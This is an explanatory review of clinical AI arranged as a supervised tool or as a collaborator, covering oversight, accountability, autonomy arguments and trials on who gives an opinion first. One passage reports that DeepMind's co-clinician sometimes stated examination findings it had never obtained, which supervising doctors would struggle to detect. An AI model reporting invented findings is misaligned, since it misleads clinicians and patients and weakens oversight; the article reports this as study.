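# Clinical AI as supervised tool or as collaborator: effects on oversight, workload and accountability

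## What "tool" and "collaborator" mean in clinical AI

Clinical AI is software trained on data to do part of the work of caring for patients, such as reading a scan, writing up a consultation or suggesting a diagnosis. Most of it gives its results to a clinician (a doctor, nurse or other professional who treats patients). Developers and hospitals can arrange this in two broad ways. When the AI is a supervised tool, it produces an output, and a clinician reviews it, decides what to do and carries the responsibility. When the AI is a collaborator, it and the clinician both reason about the case, and their views are compared side by side or discussed before anyone decides.

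Both designs normally keep some human oversight, which is a person's ability and duty to understand, check, correct or stop what an AI system does. They differ in what that person does, how long the work takes, and who is accountable when a patient is harmed.

### The main kinds of clinical AI

Most regulated clinical AI devices read medical images. They mark suspicious patches on X-rays or CT scans, or move urgent scans to the front of the queue. By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 AI devices, of which 1,039 (76.6%) were for radiology, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Authorisation is weak evidence that a device is used daily or benefits patients. Among devices authorised up to the end of 2024 that had any clinical study, only 2.4% had data from a randomised trial.

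AI scribes listen to the conversation between patient and clinician and write the visit note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Stanford HAI found that scribes spread more widely in 2025 than any other kind of clinical AI. Message drafters propose replies to the questions patients send through a hospital's online portal, and a clinician edits and sends each reply.

Diagnostic chat systems use large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text that answer in ordinary prose. They produce a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of what might be wrong. Some do very well on tests. One Microsoft system, running on an OpenAI model, solved 85.5% of a set of hard published cases, compared with roughly 20% for 21 practising physicians, who had to work without their usual reference tools. A clinician can question such a system about its answer and get a reply, which isn't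 possible with software that only marks an X-ray. Most of the debate about collaboration concerns systems of this kind.

How much of this do doctors use? In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the 1,342 US physicians who answered the question had brought at least one AI application into their practice, up from 48% in 2024. A higher figure, 81%, circulates more widely. It adds the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offers, and the survey labels the total "awareness or use". The press release, the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, presents the same 81% as physicians who use AI, which is looser than the survey itself allows. The most common applications were these:

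| Application | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patient messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Most of this use is for paperwork and looking up information. Only about one physician in six reported using AI that helps with diagnosis. The survey did not ask whether those physicians read the AI's answer before or after forming their own. The figures are self-reported, and the association did not check them against what hospitals had installed.

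### Four choices under one label

A developer who picks "tool" or "collaborator" is settling four things at once, and nothing forces them to go together.

The distinction between "tool" and "collaborator" can refer to four aspects of clinical AI. The first is the order of reasoning. The clinician can see the AI's output before or after forming a view, or the two can work separately and compare results. The second is who has the final say, including whether anything happens to the patient without a clinician's approval and whose view wins in a disagreement. The third is framing, which is how a system is named and presented to its users (tool, assistant, teammate, colleague), apart from what it does. The fourth is who answers for errors, which might be the clinician, the hospital, the developer or some mixture.

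Real systems mix features of tools and collaborators. A radiologist who reads a mammogram alone before opening the software's marks is using it as a second reader, as she would a human partner, but she still decides and signs, and she probably thinks of it as software. A chat system sold as a "colleague" is a partner in name only if every suggestion needs a doctor's signature. Conversely, a program that sorts scans by urgency may be called "decision support", but a scan at the bottom of its list waits for hours, so the software has affected that patient's care before anyone has looked at the scan.

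Distinguishing the four matters when reading the evidence, because an experiment that changes both a system's name and the order of reasoning cannot show which change caused the effect.

### One patient, two designs

Suppose a 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with tightness in his chest. It began a month ago, when he climbed stairs, and since yesterday it has also come on while he sits still. The doctor must not miss unstable angina, in which a narrowed artery deprives the heart muscle of blood and a heart attack may follow. The first tests are an electrocardiogram, which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that leaks out of damaged heart muscle. Both can look normal early on, so doctors rely heavily on the patient's account and often repeat the troponin test some hours later.

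When the AI is a supervised tool, it processes the triage nurse's note, the electrocardiogram and the first troponin result for a man with chest pain before the doctor arrives. The nurse was busy and did not write down that the pain now comes at rest. The screen shows "low risk, probable muscle strain, suitable for discharge". The doctor reads this, sees the patient, and then accepts the recommendation or overrides it by rejecting or changing it. She signs, so if the man has a heart attack that night, the record shows the decision as hers.

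The safety of this arrangement depends on whether the doctor does enough of her own work to find the missing fact. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking, even when it is wrong. At four in the morning, with a dozen people waiting, "low risk" gives her a reason to ask fewer questions, and she may drop the one about pain at rest. Anchoring is a separate problem in which the first opinion a person sees influences their judgment, whatever its source. An anchored doctor may ask every question on the list and still interpret the answers as signs of a strained muscle. More time for checking should help with automation bias, but it may do little for anchoring, because the suggestion began to influence her when she read it.

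In the collaborator design, the doctor sees the man first and enters her own assessment that he probably has unstable angina, with 70% confidence. The AI works from the nurse's note and the test results, without access to her entry, and ranks muscle strain first and angina second. The screen then shows the two assessments side by side, so she can see that they disagree and look for the cause. She asks the system what it based its ranking on, notices that the pain at rest is missing, and adds it. The revised list puts angina first. She still makes and signs the final decision, which is to keep the man in and order a second troponin test.

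This version can also go wrong, because language models can anchor too. If the AI had started from the doctor's entry, its list might have been biased towards her view, and she would have mistaken it for an independent second opinion. This matters for her confidence calibration, which is how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. A well-calibrated doctor who says "70% sure" is right in about 70 of 100 such cases. Suppose she had leaned towards muscle strain and the AI had agreed. Her confidence might rise from 70% to 95%, and she would send the man home, even though an opinion based on the same incomplete note, or on her own entry, gave her little reason to be surer.

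Responsibility diffusion also occurs, meaning that each party feels less responsible when several share a task. For example, a doctor relaxes a little because the AI has already reviewed the case, and a nurse relaxes because both the doctor and the AI have. Among human colleagues, someone may still feel responsible. Software has no sense of responsibility, so it can't compensate when the doctor feels less.

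### DeepMind's AI co-clinician

In April 2026 Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a research system that does not fit either category. In *AI co-clinician*, Karthikesalingam, Natarajan and Kohli (2026) describe "triadic care", in which AI agents help patients under the clinical authority of their physician. They call the AI a "collaborative member of the care team", but they also write that clinicians are to keep judgment and control, and that such systems are for now best used as "supportive tools".

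On the four choices, the co-clinician is partly a tool and partly a collaborator. In its patient-facing form, the AI would often reason first. The man with chest pain, for example, might talk to it by video from home before any doctor had heard his story. Its name also presents it as a partner. Karthikesalingam and colleagues give the physician the final say but do not address liability for errors. They state that the research is not yet intended for diagnosing or treating anyone.

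In its second role, the system behaves like a good, ordinary reference tool, answering clinicians' questions with evidence. Karthikesalingam and colleagues tested it on 98 realistic primary care questions, checking for wrong or missing information, and found a critical error in one. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's "AI co-clinician" beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that physicians comparing answers without knowing their source preferred the co-clinician's to those of an existing clinical AI by 67 to 26, and to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search by 63 to 30.

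*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) gave the patient-facing role a harder test. The co-clinician splits its work between two programs. A "Talker" holds the conversation, while a "Clinical Planner" tracks symptoms and possible diagnoses in the background and steers the Talker towards whatever is missing. Ten junior hospital doctors acted out 20 outpatient cases written for the study, in 120 video calls. In each call, the doctor playing the patient consulted the co-clinician, a version without the Planner, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, or one of three experienced primary care physicians, and scored the call straight afterwards.

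The physicians did better overall. They and the AI co-clinician both scored about 92% on triage, the decision about how urgently and where a patient needs care. On physical examination, the co-clinician scored 51% and the physicians 73%. On red flags, the warning signs of something dangerous, it scored 67% and they scored 87%. Across 140 comparisons (20 cases, seven areas of skill each), the physicians won 72, the AI won 19, and 49 were ties. DeepMind's announcement says the AI performed at a level "comparable to or exceeding" physicians in 68 of 140 areas, which is correct, but 49 of those 68 were ties. The actors who did the scoring knew when they were talking to a human doctor, which may have biased the result.

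Two of the failures directly affect supervision. In one of the 20 cases, a case of unstable angina, the co-clinician routinely cut the conversation short and insisted that the patient go to the emergency room. That advice is safe, but the system would not name the next tests, such as an electrocardiogram or repeated troponin. A supervising doctor would notice that gap at once. In the other failure, which Shah and colleagues call "contextual completion", the system sometimes reported examination findings that it had never obtained, because they fitted the way the case seemed to be going. This failure is much harder to notice, because a doctor who reads a summary of the call would have to watch the recording or examine the patient again to tell an invented finding from a real one.

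The finding that doctors do better no longer holds in newer results. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (August 2026), Nagda, Lee and colleagues tested a related Google system, AMIE, on 100 cases with professional patient actors. A separate panel of physicians scored AMIE at 83% and ten primary care physicians at 68%. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases, against 77% for the physicians. Its largest lead was in observing and examining the patient, where the co-clinician had been weak three months earlier. AMIE still made errors a supervisor would want to catch, such as failing to notice in one call that the actor had moved the wrong knee.

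The size of that lead is uncertain. Physicians scored 85% in the first study and 68% in the second, so the results depend a good deal on which doctors take part, which cases they get and who does the marking. Both studies also used actors instead of real patients. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, call studies with real patients an essential next step. Google has so far completed a small one with a text-only AMIE and is running a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care. It has also built g-AMIE, a version designed around physician review.

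The August result changes the case for the triad. Shah and colleagues concluded that AI of this kind is "most safely advanced" in a three-way arrangement, and they relied on the AI's weakness in examinations and red flags. If the AI now outscores a typical physician on examinations, that part of the reasoning is weaker, and physician authority needs other grounds, such as rare but serious errors or the need for someone to answer to the patient. Neither study tested the arrangement. In both, AI and doctors saw the same actors separately, and no physician supervised the AI. The idea that the three parties together do better than a doctor or an AI alone is still a hypothesis, as Karthikesalingam and colleagues called it in April.

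## Arguments for a tool, for a collaborator, and for neither

DeepMind's three-way arrangement is still untested, so the choice between a tool and a collaborator rests heavily on argument. The American Medical Association (AMA) wants AI to stay a supervised tool, mainly because software cannot be held accountable for what it does. Others want AI to be a collaborator that also reasons about the patient, because two opinions should catch more errors than one. In August 2026, four writers in JAMA, the AMA's journal, rejected both designs for some kinds of work, arguing that AI would soon do that work better with no doctor involved.

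### A clinician must answer for the decision

The argument for a tool does not need AI to be bad at medicine. It runs like this:

1. When a medical decision harms a patient, someone who owed that patient care must answer for it and face the consequences.
2. Software owes patients no duty and has no goals in common with them, and no court or medical board can punish it.
3. Nobody should have to answer for a decision that she does not control.
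4. So a clinician must hold the final authority.

At its annual meeting in June 2026, the AMA adopted a policy that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker. For software that advises doctors, it wants standards that let physicians see the evidence behind an answer. It also wants limits on health insurers, some of which use AI when deciding whether to pay for treatment. It opposes replacing a physician's review in these decisions with autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, and it calls for regular audits, including after significant changes to a model.

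Two months later, the AMA published a broader statement, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), developed with support from the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe). It lists five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians: human connection, clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, stewardship of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA expects patients to keep relying on physicians for accountability that technology alone can't provide. It accepts that other professionals, patients and technology may take over some of physicians' current work, and wants physicians to help decide which tasks.

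An association of doctors has an obvious interest in this conclusion, as do its members. eMarketer's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes a survey by the physician network Sermo in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations. The survey shows how popular the position is among doctors, but whether it is right depends on the argument's premises.

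Philosophers and ethicists have done more than the AMA to defend the claim about software. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* uses the medical ethicist Edmund Pellegrino's test, under which a moral agent has to understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility. AI does none of these, so a clinician cannot hand her accountability over to it. Cañas (2022), in *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents*, argues that people who collaborate share responsibility for the result because each supervises the other. If only one partner supervises the other, neither can be co-responsible for what the other does.

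Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) argue in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* that "collaboration" implies two parties of similar status, and that AI systems lack that status. A machine may have a good deal of freedom in how it reaches a goal, but a human always chose the goal, and that human's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. The paper is about AI at work in general, but the point also applies to hospitals. If a hospital buys a triage program to shorten its queues, and the program labels a man with chest pain "low risk", the label serves the hospital's aim, which may or may not be his. His doctor works for the same hospital, but she also has her own duty to him. *Instrumental Robots* draws on the philosophy of action to add that parties need a shared intention to do something together rather than merely side by side.

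These points about software do not establish that a clinician must approve each decision. Hospitals and companies also owe duties, and courts can make them pay damages. Laboratory analysers release routine blood results without a doctor checking each one, and the laboratory and its director are accountable for them. Accountability requires a person or an institution to answer for the machine, but the claim that this must always be the doctor at the bedside needs a further argument.

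The demand for control is also harder to meet than the AMA's policy suggests. DiMe's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a review written to prepare the meeting behind the August statement, warns that "human in the loop" only describes a position in a workflow. Real supervision requires time, information and the authority to overrule the system, and the review finds that many current systems don't reliably give clinicians these. For an extreme case from insurance, the AMA's 2024 report *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* cites ProPublica's finding that Cigna denied 300,000 claims in two months with an average of 1.2 seconds of review each. A reviewer with so little time has responsibility without control, which the argument was meant to rule out. People may put her in that position unintentionally. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological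 and behavioural responses*, which compares how people deal with artificial agents and with other people, found that they attribute less responsibility to the agents, so the human partner may end up with more than her share.

The argument supports keeping an accountable party with real control well, but it supports the rest of the tool design much less. It doesn't require the doctor to read the AI's answer before she forms her own, and a doctor who argues a case through with an AI and then signs the decision satisfies every premise.

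### Two reasoners are better than one

Advocates of a collaborator often begin by arguing that a hospital wastes most of what a capable system could offer if it uses the system only to look up guidelines. Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internal medicine physicians did so in about 16% of 302. Advocates conclude that if a system can reason at that level, it should also reason about the patient, while the clinician contributes what the system lacks.

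*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary in *Diagnostic and Interventional Radiology* from a Northwestern University laboratory, argues that medicine needs AI teammates rather than AI doctors. AI would rapidly synthesize data, recognize patterns and handle routine documentation, while the clinician would bring context, ethical judgment and accountability.

The commentary's evidence does not fully support its slogan. Its clearest successes are AI scribes and a Microsoft system that gathers the material for a tumour board, the meeting where specialists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. Both save time on preparation and paperwork, but neither debates a diagnosis as a partner would, and scribes are among the clearest examples of a supervised tool in clinical AI.

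The commentary also describes a Stanford experiment on teams of AI programs that is in tension with the argument from waste. The researchers built a team from the best program for each step of a diagnosis. One component interpreted laboratory results with 85.5% accuracy, yet the whole team reached the right diagnosis in only 67.7% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a team of weaker programs that worked better together. The teams included no clinicians, but the result is a reason not to assume that an excellent AI and a good doctor will make an excellent pair.

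A better argument for the collaborator is that if a doctor and an AI make mistakes for different reasons, they will rarely both be wrong about the same patient. When their diagnoses differ, at least one is wrong, so the case deserves another look. Comparing the two diagnoses therefore exposes errors that either would miss alone.

How well this works depends on whether the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent. The table uses a hypothetical example in which both make a yes-or-no diagnosis for the same 100 patients, and the doctor gets 20 wrong and the AI gets 10 wrong. It compares independent errors with the worst case, in which the AI is wrong only on patients the doctor also gets wrong.

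| Out of 100 patients | Independent errors | AI's errors all shared with the doctor |
|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 26 | 10 |
| They agree and are right | 72 | 80 |
| They agree and are wrong | 2 | 10 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | about 3% | about 11% |

The comparison reveals 18 of the doctor's 20 mistakes when errors are independent, but only 10 when they are shared. Shared errors also make agreement a much weaker sign that both are right. A doctor and an AI working from the same incomplete triage note are closer to the shared-error case in the right-hand column than they appear.

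In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, the philosophers Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel (2021) work out what a doctor should do about such disagreements, starting with the case of two human doctors. These doctors are epistemic peers, meaning they are equally well placed to judge the question. If they disagree on the same evidence, each should become less confident, and the doctor in charge owes a justification if she sticks to her view. They can settle the matter by exchanging reasons.

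Kempt and Nagel do not extend this to AI. They argue that a diagnostic AI may be very accurate and still not be a peer, because it doesn't reach its answers through reasons that a doctor could challenge. When the AI contradicts her, the doctor must either follow a recommendation she can't confirm or reject it without being able to explain properly why.

Kempt and Nagel's solution is a "rule of disagreement". The doctor makes her diagnosis first, then the AI gives its own. If the two match, she goes ahead; if they differ too much, she asks another human doctor. The rule makes some use of the AI's accuracy without assigning responsibility to the software. In a summary for a wider audience, *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), they warn that if the AI goes first, a doctor could work backwards from its answer to a diagnosis that fits. They suggest software that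 only reacts to a diagnosis the doctor has already made.

The rule is weak when the doctor and the machine agree. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply that a doctor must justify accepting a machine's confirmation as well as rejecting its dissent. The table shows that under shared errors, a doctor who proceeds on every match is wrong about one time in nine. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) gives a practical test, drawn from groups of AI programs that discuss a case. Agreement has value only if the later participant went back to the source material and added evidence, spotted a gap or challenged an unsupported claim.

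Disagreement between a doctor and an AI does not always mean that one of them has made an error. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a 75-year-old with shortness of breath, a small clot in the lung, kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A hypothetical AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor prefers to watch and wait, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with these drugs and fears bleeding. Guidelines allow both options, and both sides may be partly right. Pozzi and colleagues argue that some disagreements are worth having and need not be overcome. A third doctor could break the tie, but it is more useful to learn that the evidence is thin and that the patient's own view of the risks should therefore count for a lot.

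Adding other people's opinions doesn't reliably improve how people use an AI's advice either. In the experiment behind *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), people who saw other people's opinions alongside an AI's relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but also when it was right and the other people wrongly disagreed with it. Doctors making a diagnosis may behave differently, though they too have to decide how much weight to give an AI's opinion. In the interviews for *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, clinicians who check for skin cancer variously compared AI's second opinion to that of a more expert colleague, a peer and a less expert colleague.

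Kempt and Nagel wrote before chat systems could defend an answer in prose, which weakens their claim that an AI system has no reasons to exchange with a doctor. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer, but a doctor can still check them against the patient, which is how the doctor in the chest-pain example found the missing fact. That may be enough to catch errors. It does not make the system a peer in the sense relevant to responsibility, but a collaborator design does not need the system to be one as long as a clinician decides.

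### AI alone, at least for some of the work

Both designs assume that a doctor and an AI together do better than the AI by itself. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, deny this. Their argument is short:

1. AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five mental tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The gap will probably widen as AI improves and doctors who lean on it lose skill.
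2. When AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, it is also better than the two combined.
3. So for these tasks the best care will come from AI alone.

They expect such systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030. They are arguing against the physician and writer Robert Wachter, who had predicted that AI-aided doctors would give the best care and that AI on its own would be medicine's "economy class". Two of the four authors have money at stake. Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist who invests in technology, and Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai.

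A doctor can make a good AI's results worse by overriding its right answers. Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, gave Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. The doctor has almost nothing to fix, so most of her corrections will be mistakes. Let *a* be the share of cases the AI gets right, *w* the share of its right answers that the doctor wrongly overrides, and *c* the share of its wrong answers that she corrects. The doctor and the AI together are then correct in *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases, which is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is larger than *aw*.

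Whether supervision helps depends on how good the AI is, how selectively the doctor overrides it, and what the errors are. Emanuel's AI makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases. A doctor who catches all 10 but wrongly overrides one right answer in 500 adds about 20 errors, so the pair does worse than the AI alone. If the AI were right only 90% of the time, it would make 1,000 errors, and the same doctor, even if she caught only half of them, would remove 500 and add 18. Even in the first case, most patients would want the doctor there if the 10 errors she catches are missed heart attacks and the 20 she adds are unnecessary nights in hospital.

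The best-known evidence on combining humans and AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from several fields, including medicine. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but a little under a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to bring gains when the humans were stronger and losses when the AI was. This pattern is good evidence that Emanuel and colleagues' second premise holds as a tendency.

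This evidence does not show that the premise always holds. The results varied a great deal between experiments, and all of them appeared before the middle of 2023, so they are weak evidence about today's chat systems. Very few experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance. More commonly, a person saw the AI's answer and then decided. That is only one way of combining the two, and researchers at Stanford, Harvard and Microsoft have since tried changing who goes first. Later evidence on doctors is mixed. Emanuel and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which, according to Advisory Board, adding doctors led to significantly worse results than the AI achieved alone. DiMe, reviewing the field in May 2026, concluded that AI assistance makes some clinicians more accurate and others less so, with no reliable way to predict who will benefit.

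If combining doctors and AI is the problem, hospitals can divide the work and leave doctors in charge of part of it. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol propose this "role separation" for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025). In one version, the AI does an early stage, such as collecting the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images. In another, the radiologist interprets first and the AI drafts the report. In a third, the hospital allocates whole cases, so that AI alone reads some scans, a radiologist alone reads others, and both work on the rest. This position is more modest than Emanuel and colleagues', because AI needs to be better only on the cases it receives.

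Some of this already exists. ChestLink, a program with European certification, reports certain normal chest X-rays with no radiologist involved, and some breast screening uses AI to decide how many radiologists read a mammogram. Even *Beyond autonomy*, which opposes AI doctors, accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume sorting of this kind. The two camps are closer than their titles suggest, and they disagree mostly about how difficult and dangerous a case AI should handle alone.

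Role separation moves the risk to the step where a person or program sorts the cases. The man with chest pain looks low-risk if the note omits his pain at rest. A system that sends low-risk patients to AI alone would send him there, and no doctor would ask him about pain at rest. Sorting by the AI's own confidence has the same weakness, because no doctor would review its confident errors. A hospital would need to check a random sample of the AI-only cases to find out how often such errors happen.

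The question of who is accountable for AI-only cases also supports the argument for a tool. A summary by the medical reference service epocrates notes that payment systems have no category for care without a clinician, and that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. Lawmakers could change all of this, but until they do, a hospital that adopts AI-only care takes on a risk that existing rules were not written to handle.

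### What accuracy on written cases leaves out

Much of the evidence that AI outperforms doctors comes from vignettes, which are written cases used in place of real patients. Whoever writes a vignette has already asked the questions, examined the patient and picked out what matters, so a model that solves it has shown that it can reason from a good summary. Google's studies with actors go further because the AI has to take the history itself, but they don't test how it responds when a patient's illness gets worse.

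Models also tend to score lower on tasks that are closer to clinical practice. DiMe reports that models that score 84 to 90% on tests of medical knowledge score 45 to 69% on clinical decision-making and 40 to 50% on patient safety. These figures describe older models, and DiMe cautions that many systems in the published literature no longer resemble those in use. The size of the drop is still a reason not to treat an exam score as a measure of the quality of care.

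Better clinical processes do not always make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, a reply to the JAMA article, draws on decades of work on hospital quality, in which better scores on measurable steps often failed to improve health. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, where clinicians with an AI support system documented diagnoses and treatment plans better, but treatment failed just as often. DiMe reports that AI-assisted workflows in urgent care cut diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, which is encouraging but does not establish whether patients' health improved.

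The Kenyan result is awkward for both sides. It undercuts Emanuel and colleagues' reliance on good process scores as proof of good care. But the disappointing outcome came from clinicians working with AI, which is the kind of care the AMA defends, so it provides no direct evidence about AI alone.

Defenders of doctors often point to something harder to measure. In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked Axios whether anyone with chest pain would really want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant who wrote Advisory Board's commentary on the dispute, recalls intensive care patients who worried her although their scans and scores were stable, and says that acting on instinct changed the outcome. Such cases surely occur, but anecdotes can't show whether they are more common than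 hunches that led to a needless scan, because clinicians remember the successful hunches better.

A trial could randomly assign real patients to AI alone, a clinician alone or both together, and count missed heart attacks, needless admissions and deaths. Ranji asks for real-world comparisons that measure outcomes, safety and patients' experience before anyone replaces clinicians, or clinician-AI teams, with AI alone.

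## Who gives an opinion first

Before comparing AI alone, a clinician alone and the two together, a trial would have to define how the two work together, including who gives an opinion first, because the order may change both opinions.

### Four possible orders

The chest-pain example included two of the orders. The doctor read the supervised tool's answer before she saw the patient (AI-first), but recorded her own view before she saw the collaborator's (clinician-first). Researchers also call the clinician-first order a serial or two-step workflow, or AI as a second opinion.

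In the concurrent, or one-step, workflow, the AI's output appears beside the case notes from the start, and the doctor moves between them as she likes. In practice this can be close to AI-first, since she can read the AI's answer before anything else.

The AI can also act as a reviewer. The doctor works as usual and types her notes while the AI reads them in the background. If it finds no problem, it doesn't interrupt her. If she is about to send the man home without a second troponin test, it shows an alert that she has to look at before she can go on.

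When the clinician answers first, the system can either show the AI that answer or withhold it. In the chest-pain example, the AI had no access to the doctor's entry, but some systems read the doctor's answer before giving their own and may echo it.

### An early test with X-rays

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it matters if professionals see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own, whereas most earlier experiments had used members of the public. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars looked at 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An image-reading AI gave a confidence score for every finding and marked those scoring 60% or more with a red triangle. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional reading before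 seeing the AI's output and could then revise it.

Radiologists who saw the AI's results at once followed them more often, reporting 71% of the findings it flagged, against 65% for those who read first. The 60% cut-off helps test whether this was anchoring, because findings scored at 58% and 62% look much alike, but only the second has a triangle. Among radiologists who saw the AI's results at once, the share who reported a finding rose from 20% just below the cut-off to 48% just above it, compared with a rise from 25% to 40% among those who read first. Some of the rise must come from the findings themselves, since it appeared in both groups, but the larger rise in the first group suggests that the triangle also had an effect. This effect almost disappeared for findings that needed urgent care.

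Following the AI helped only slightly, because the radiologists also followed it when it was wrong. On findings that radiologists normally agree about, those who saw the AI's opinion at once were right 96% of the time when the AI was right and 62% when it was wrong. Those who read the images first were right 94% and 66% of the time, respectively. Overall accuracy was 91% for those who saw the AI at once and 90% for those who read first, both below the AI's own 94%.

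The eight radiologists who read first kept their independence but largely ignored an AI that was more accurate than they were. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI's flags. They called the AI helpful on 17% of images, against 36% in the other group, although with so few participants this difference could be due to chance. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image, so giving a provisional reading did not noticeably slow the radiologists down.

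This study was small and used single images without the animals' histories, and the AI could not explain its answers. A language model can give reasons for its answers, which might make doctors more willing to revise their opinions, or easier to mislead.

### The Everett trial

In an early trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues in 2024, doctors who could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as they liked did not diagnose written cases significantly better than doctors with ordinary reference sources. They also did significantly worse than GPT-4 alone, which had a median score of 92%. The median for doctors without GPT-4 was 74%. One proposed explanation was that doctors did not know how to prompt the model well.

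The follow-up trial gave doctors a fixed procedure. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026, wrote a long instruction that turned GPT-4 into a diagnostic partner, with no retraining of the model. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, each had an hour to work through up to six written cases drawn from real patients. It went like this:

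1. In the AI-first group (27 physicians), the doctor pasted in the case and read the AI's five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group (43 physicians), the doctor answered first with the help of ordinary sources such as Google or PubMed, then pasted in the case together with those answers.
2. The system set the doctor's and the AI's diagnoses side by side in a synthesis, which marked where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis. The AI-second group saw it immediately, while the AI-first group could ask for it.
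3. The doctor could question or argue with the AI, then submitted a final answer.

Physicians scored each answer out of 19 points without knowing where it came from. Most points were for plausible diagnoses and the evidence for and against them. Four were for the final diagnosis and the next steps, which Everett and colleagues call clinically actionable decisions.

| Who answered | Average score | Cases scored |
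|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% | 146 |
| Doctors, AI second | 82% | 146 |
| Doctors, AI first | 85% | 108 |
| AI alone | 87% | 30 |

Both AI groups did significantly better than the 75% baseline, but the three-point gap between them was not significant. The data are consistent with anything from an advantage of about eight points for AI-first to one of about two points for AI-second, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of ten points or more.

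Everett and colleagues give the figure for AI alone as 87% in their results, 90% in their abstract and 89.5% in their discussion. The 89.5% is a median and the 87% appears to be an average, which would explain most of the difference. The abstract compares the 90% with averages for the doctors, which makes the AI's lead over AI-first doctors look like five points instead of two. Neither lead was statistically significant.

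The study had no separate group of doctors working without AI, which weakens the baseline. The 75% is the AI-second group's score before they saw the AI's answers, so the rise to 82% compares the same doctors on the same cases. Some of that rise could come from taking a second look at a case, which might help even without AI. For the AI-first group, the comparison is between different doctors. Random assignment should make the two groups similar, but Everett and colleagues assigned whole sessions of up to five people, which balances groups less reliably than assigning people one by one.

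AI-first doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on actionable decisions, with a plausible range from 1 to 16. That is about a third of a point per case on a four-point scale. This was one of several secondary comparisons in a trial that Everett and colleagues call exploratory, so it is only a lead worth following up. They suspect, plausibly, that an AI's answer is more persuasive when doctors see it before forming their own. The AI in this trial was usually right, so being persuaded by it improved the score. With a weaker AI or harder cases, the same influence would lower the score, and the trial of wrong AI advice in the next section bears on how much.

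In the AI-second group, doctors' actionable scores rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83 after they saw the AI's answer. (These total 147, one more than the number of cases in the group.) Many of the unchanged cases had no room to improve, since 61 already had full marks. Of the roughly 85 answers that could have improved, about six in ten did. The system performed very well overall but made about one case in 12 worse. Eleven of those 12 cases lost one point, and the other lost two. Everett and colleagues did not estimate whether any of the lost points would have harmed a patient.

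AI-first cases took 631 seconds on average and AI-second cases took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six doctors in the AI-second group had not followed the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. Excluding them raised the AI-second average to 723 seconds and made the difference statistically significant. That analysis was done after the fact and removed people from only one group, so it is weak evidence that AI-first is faster.

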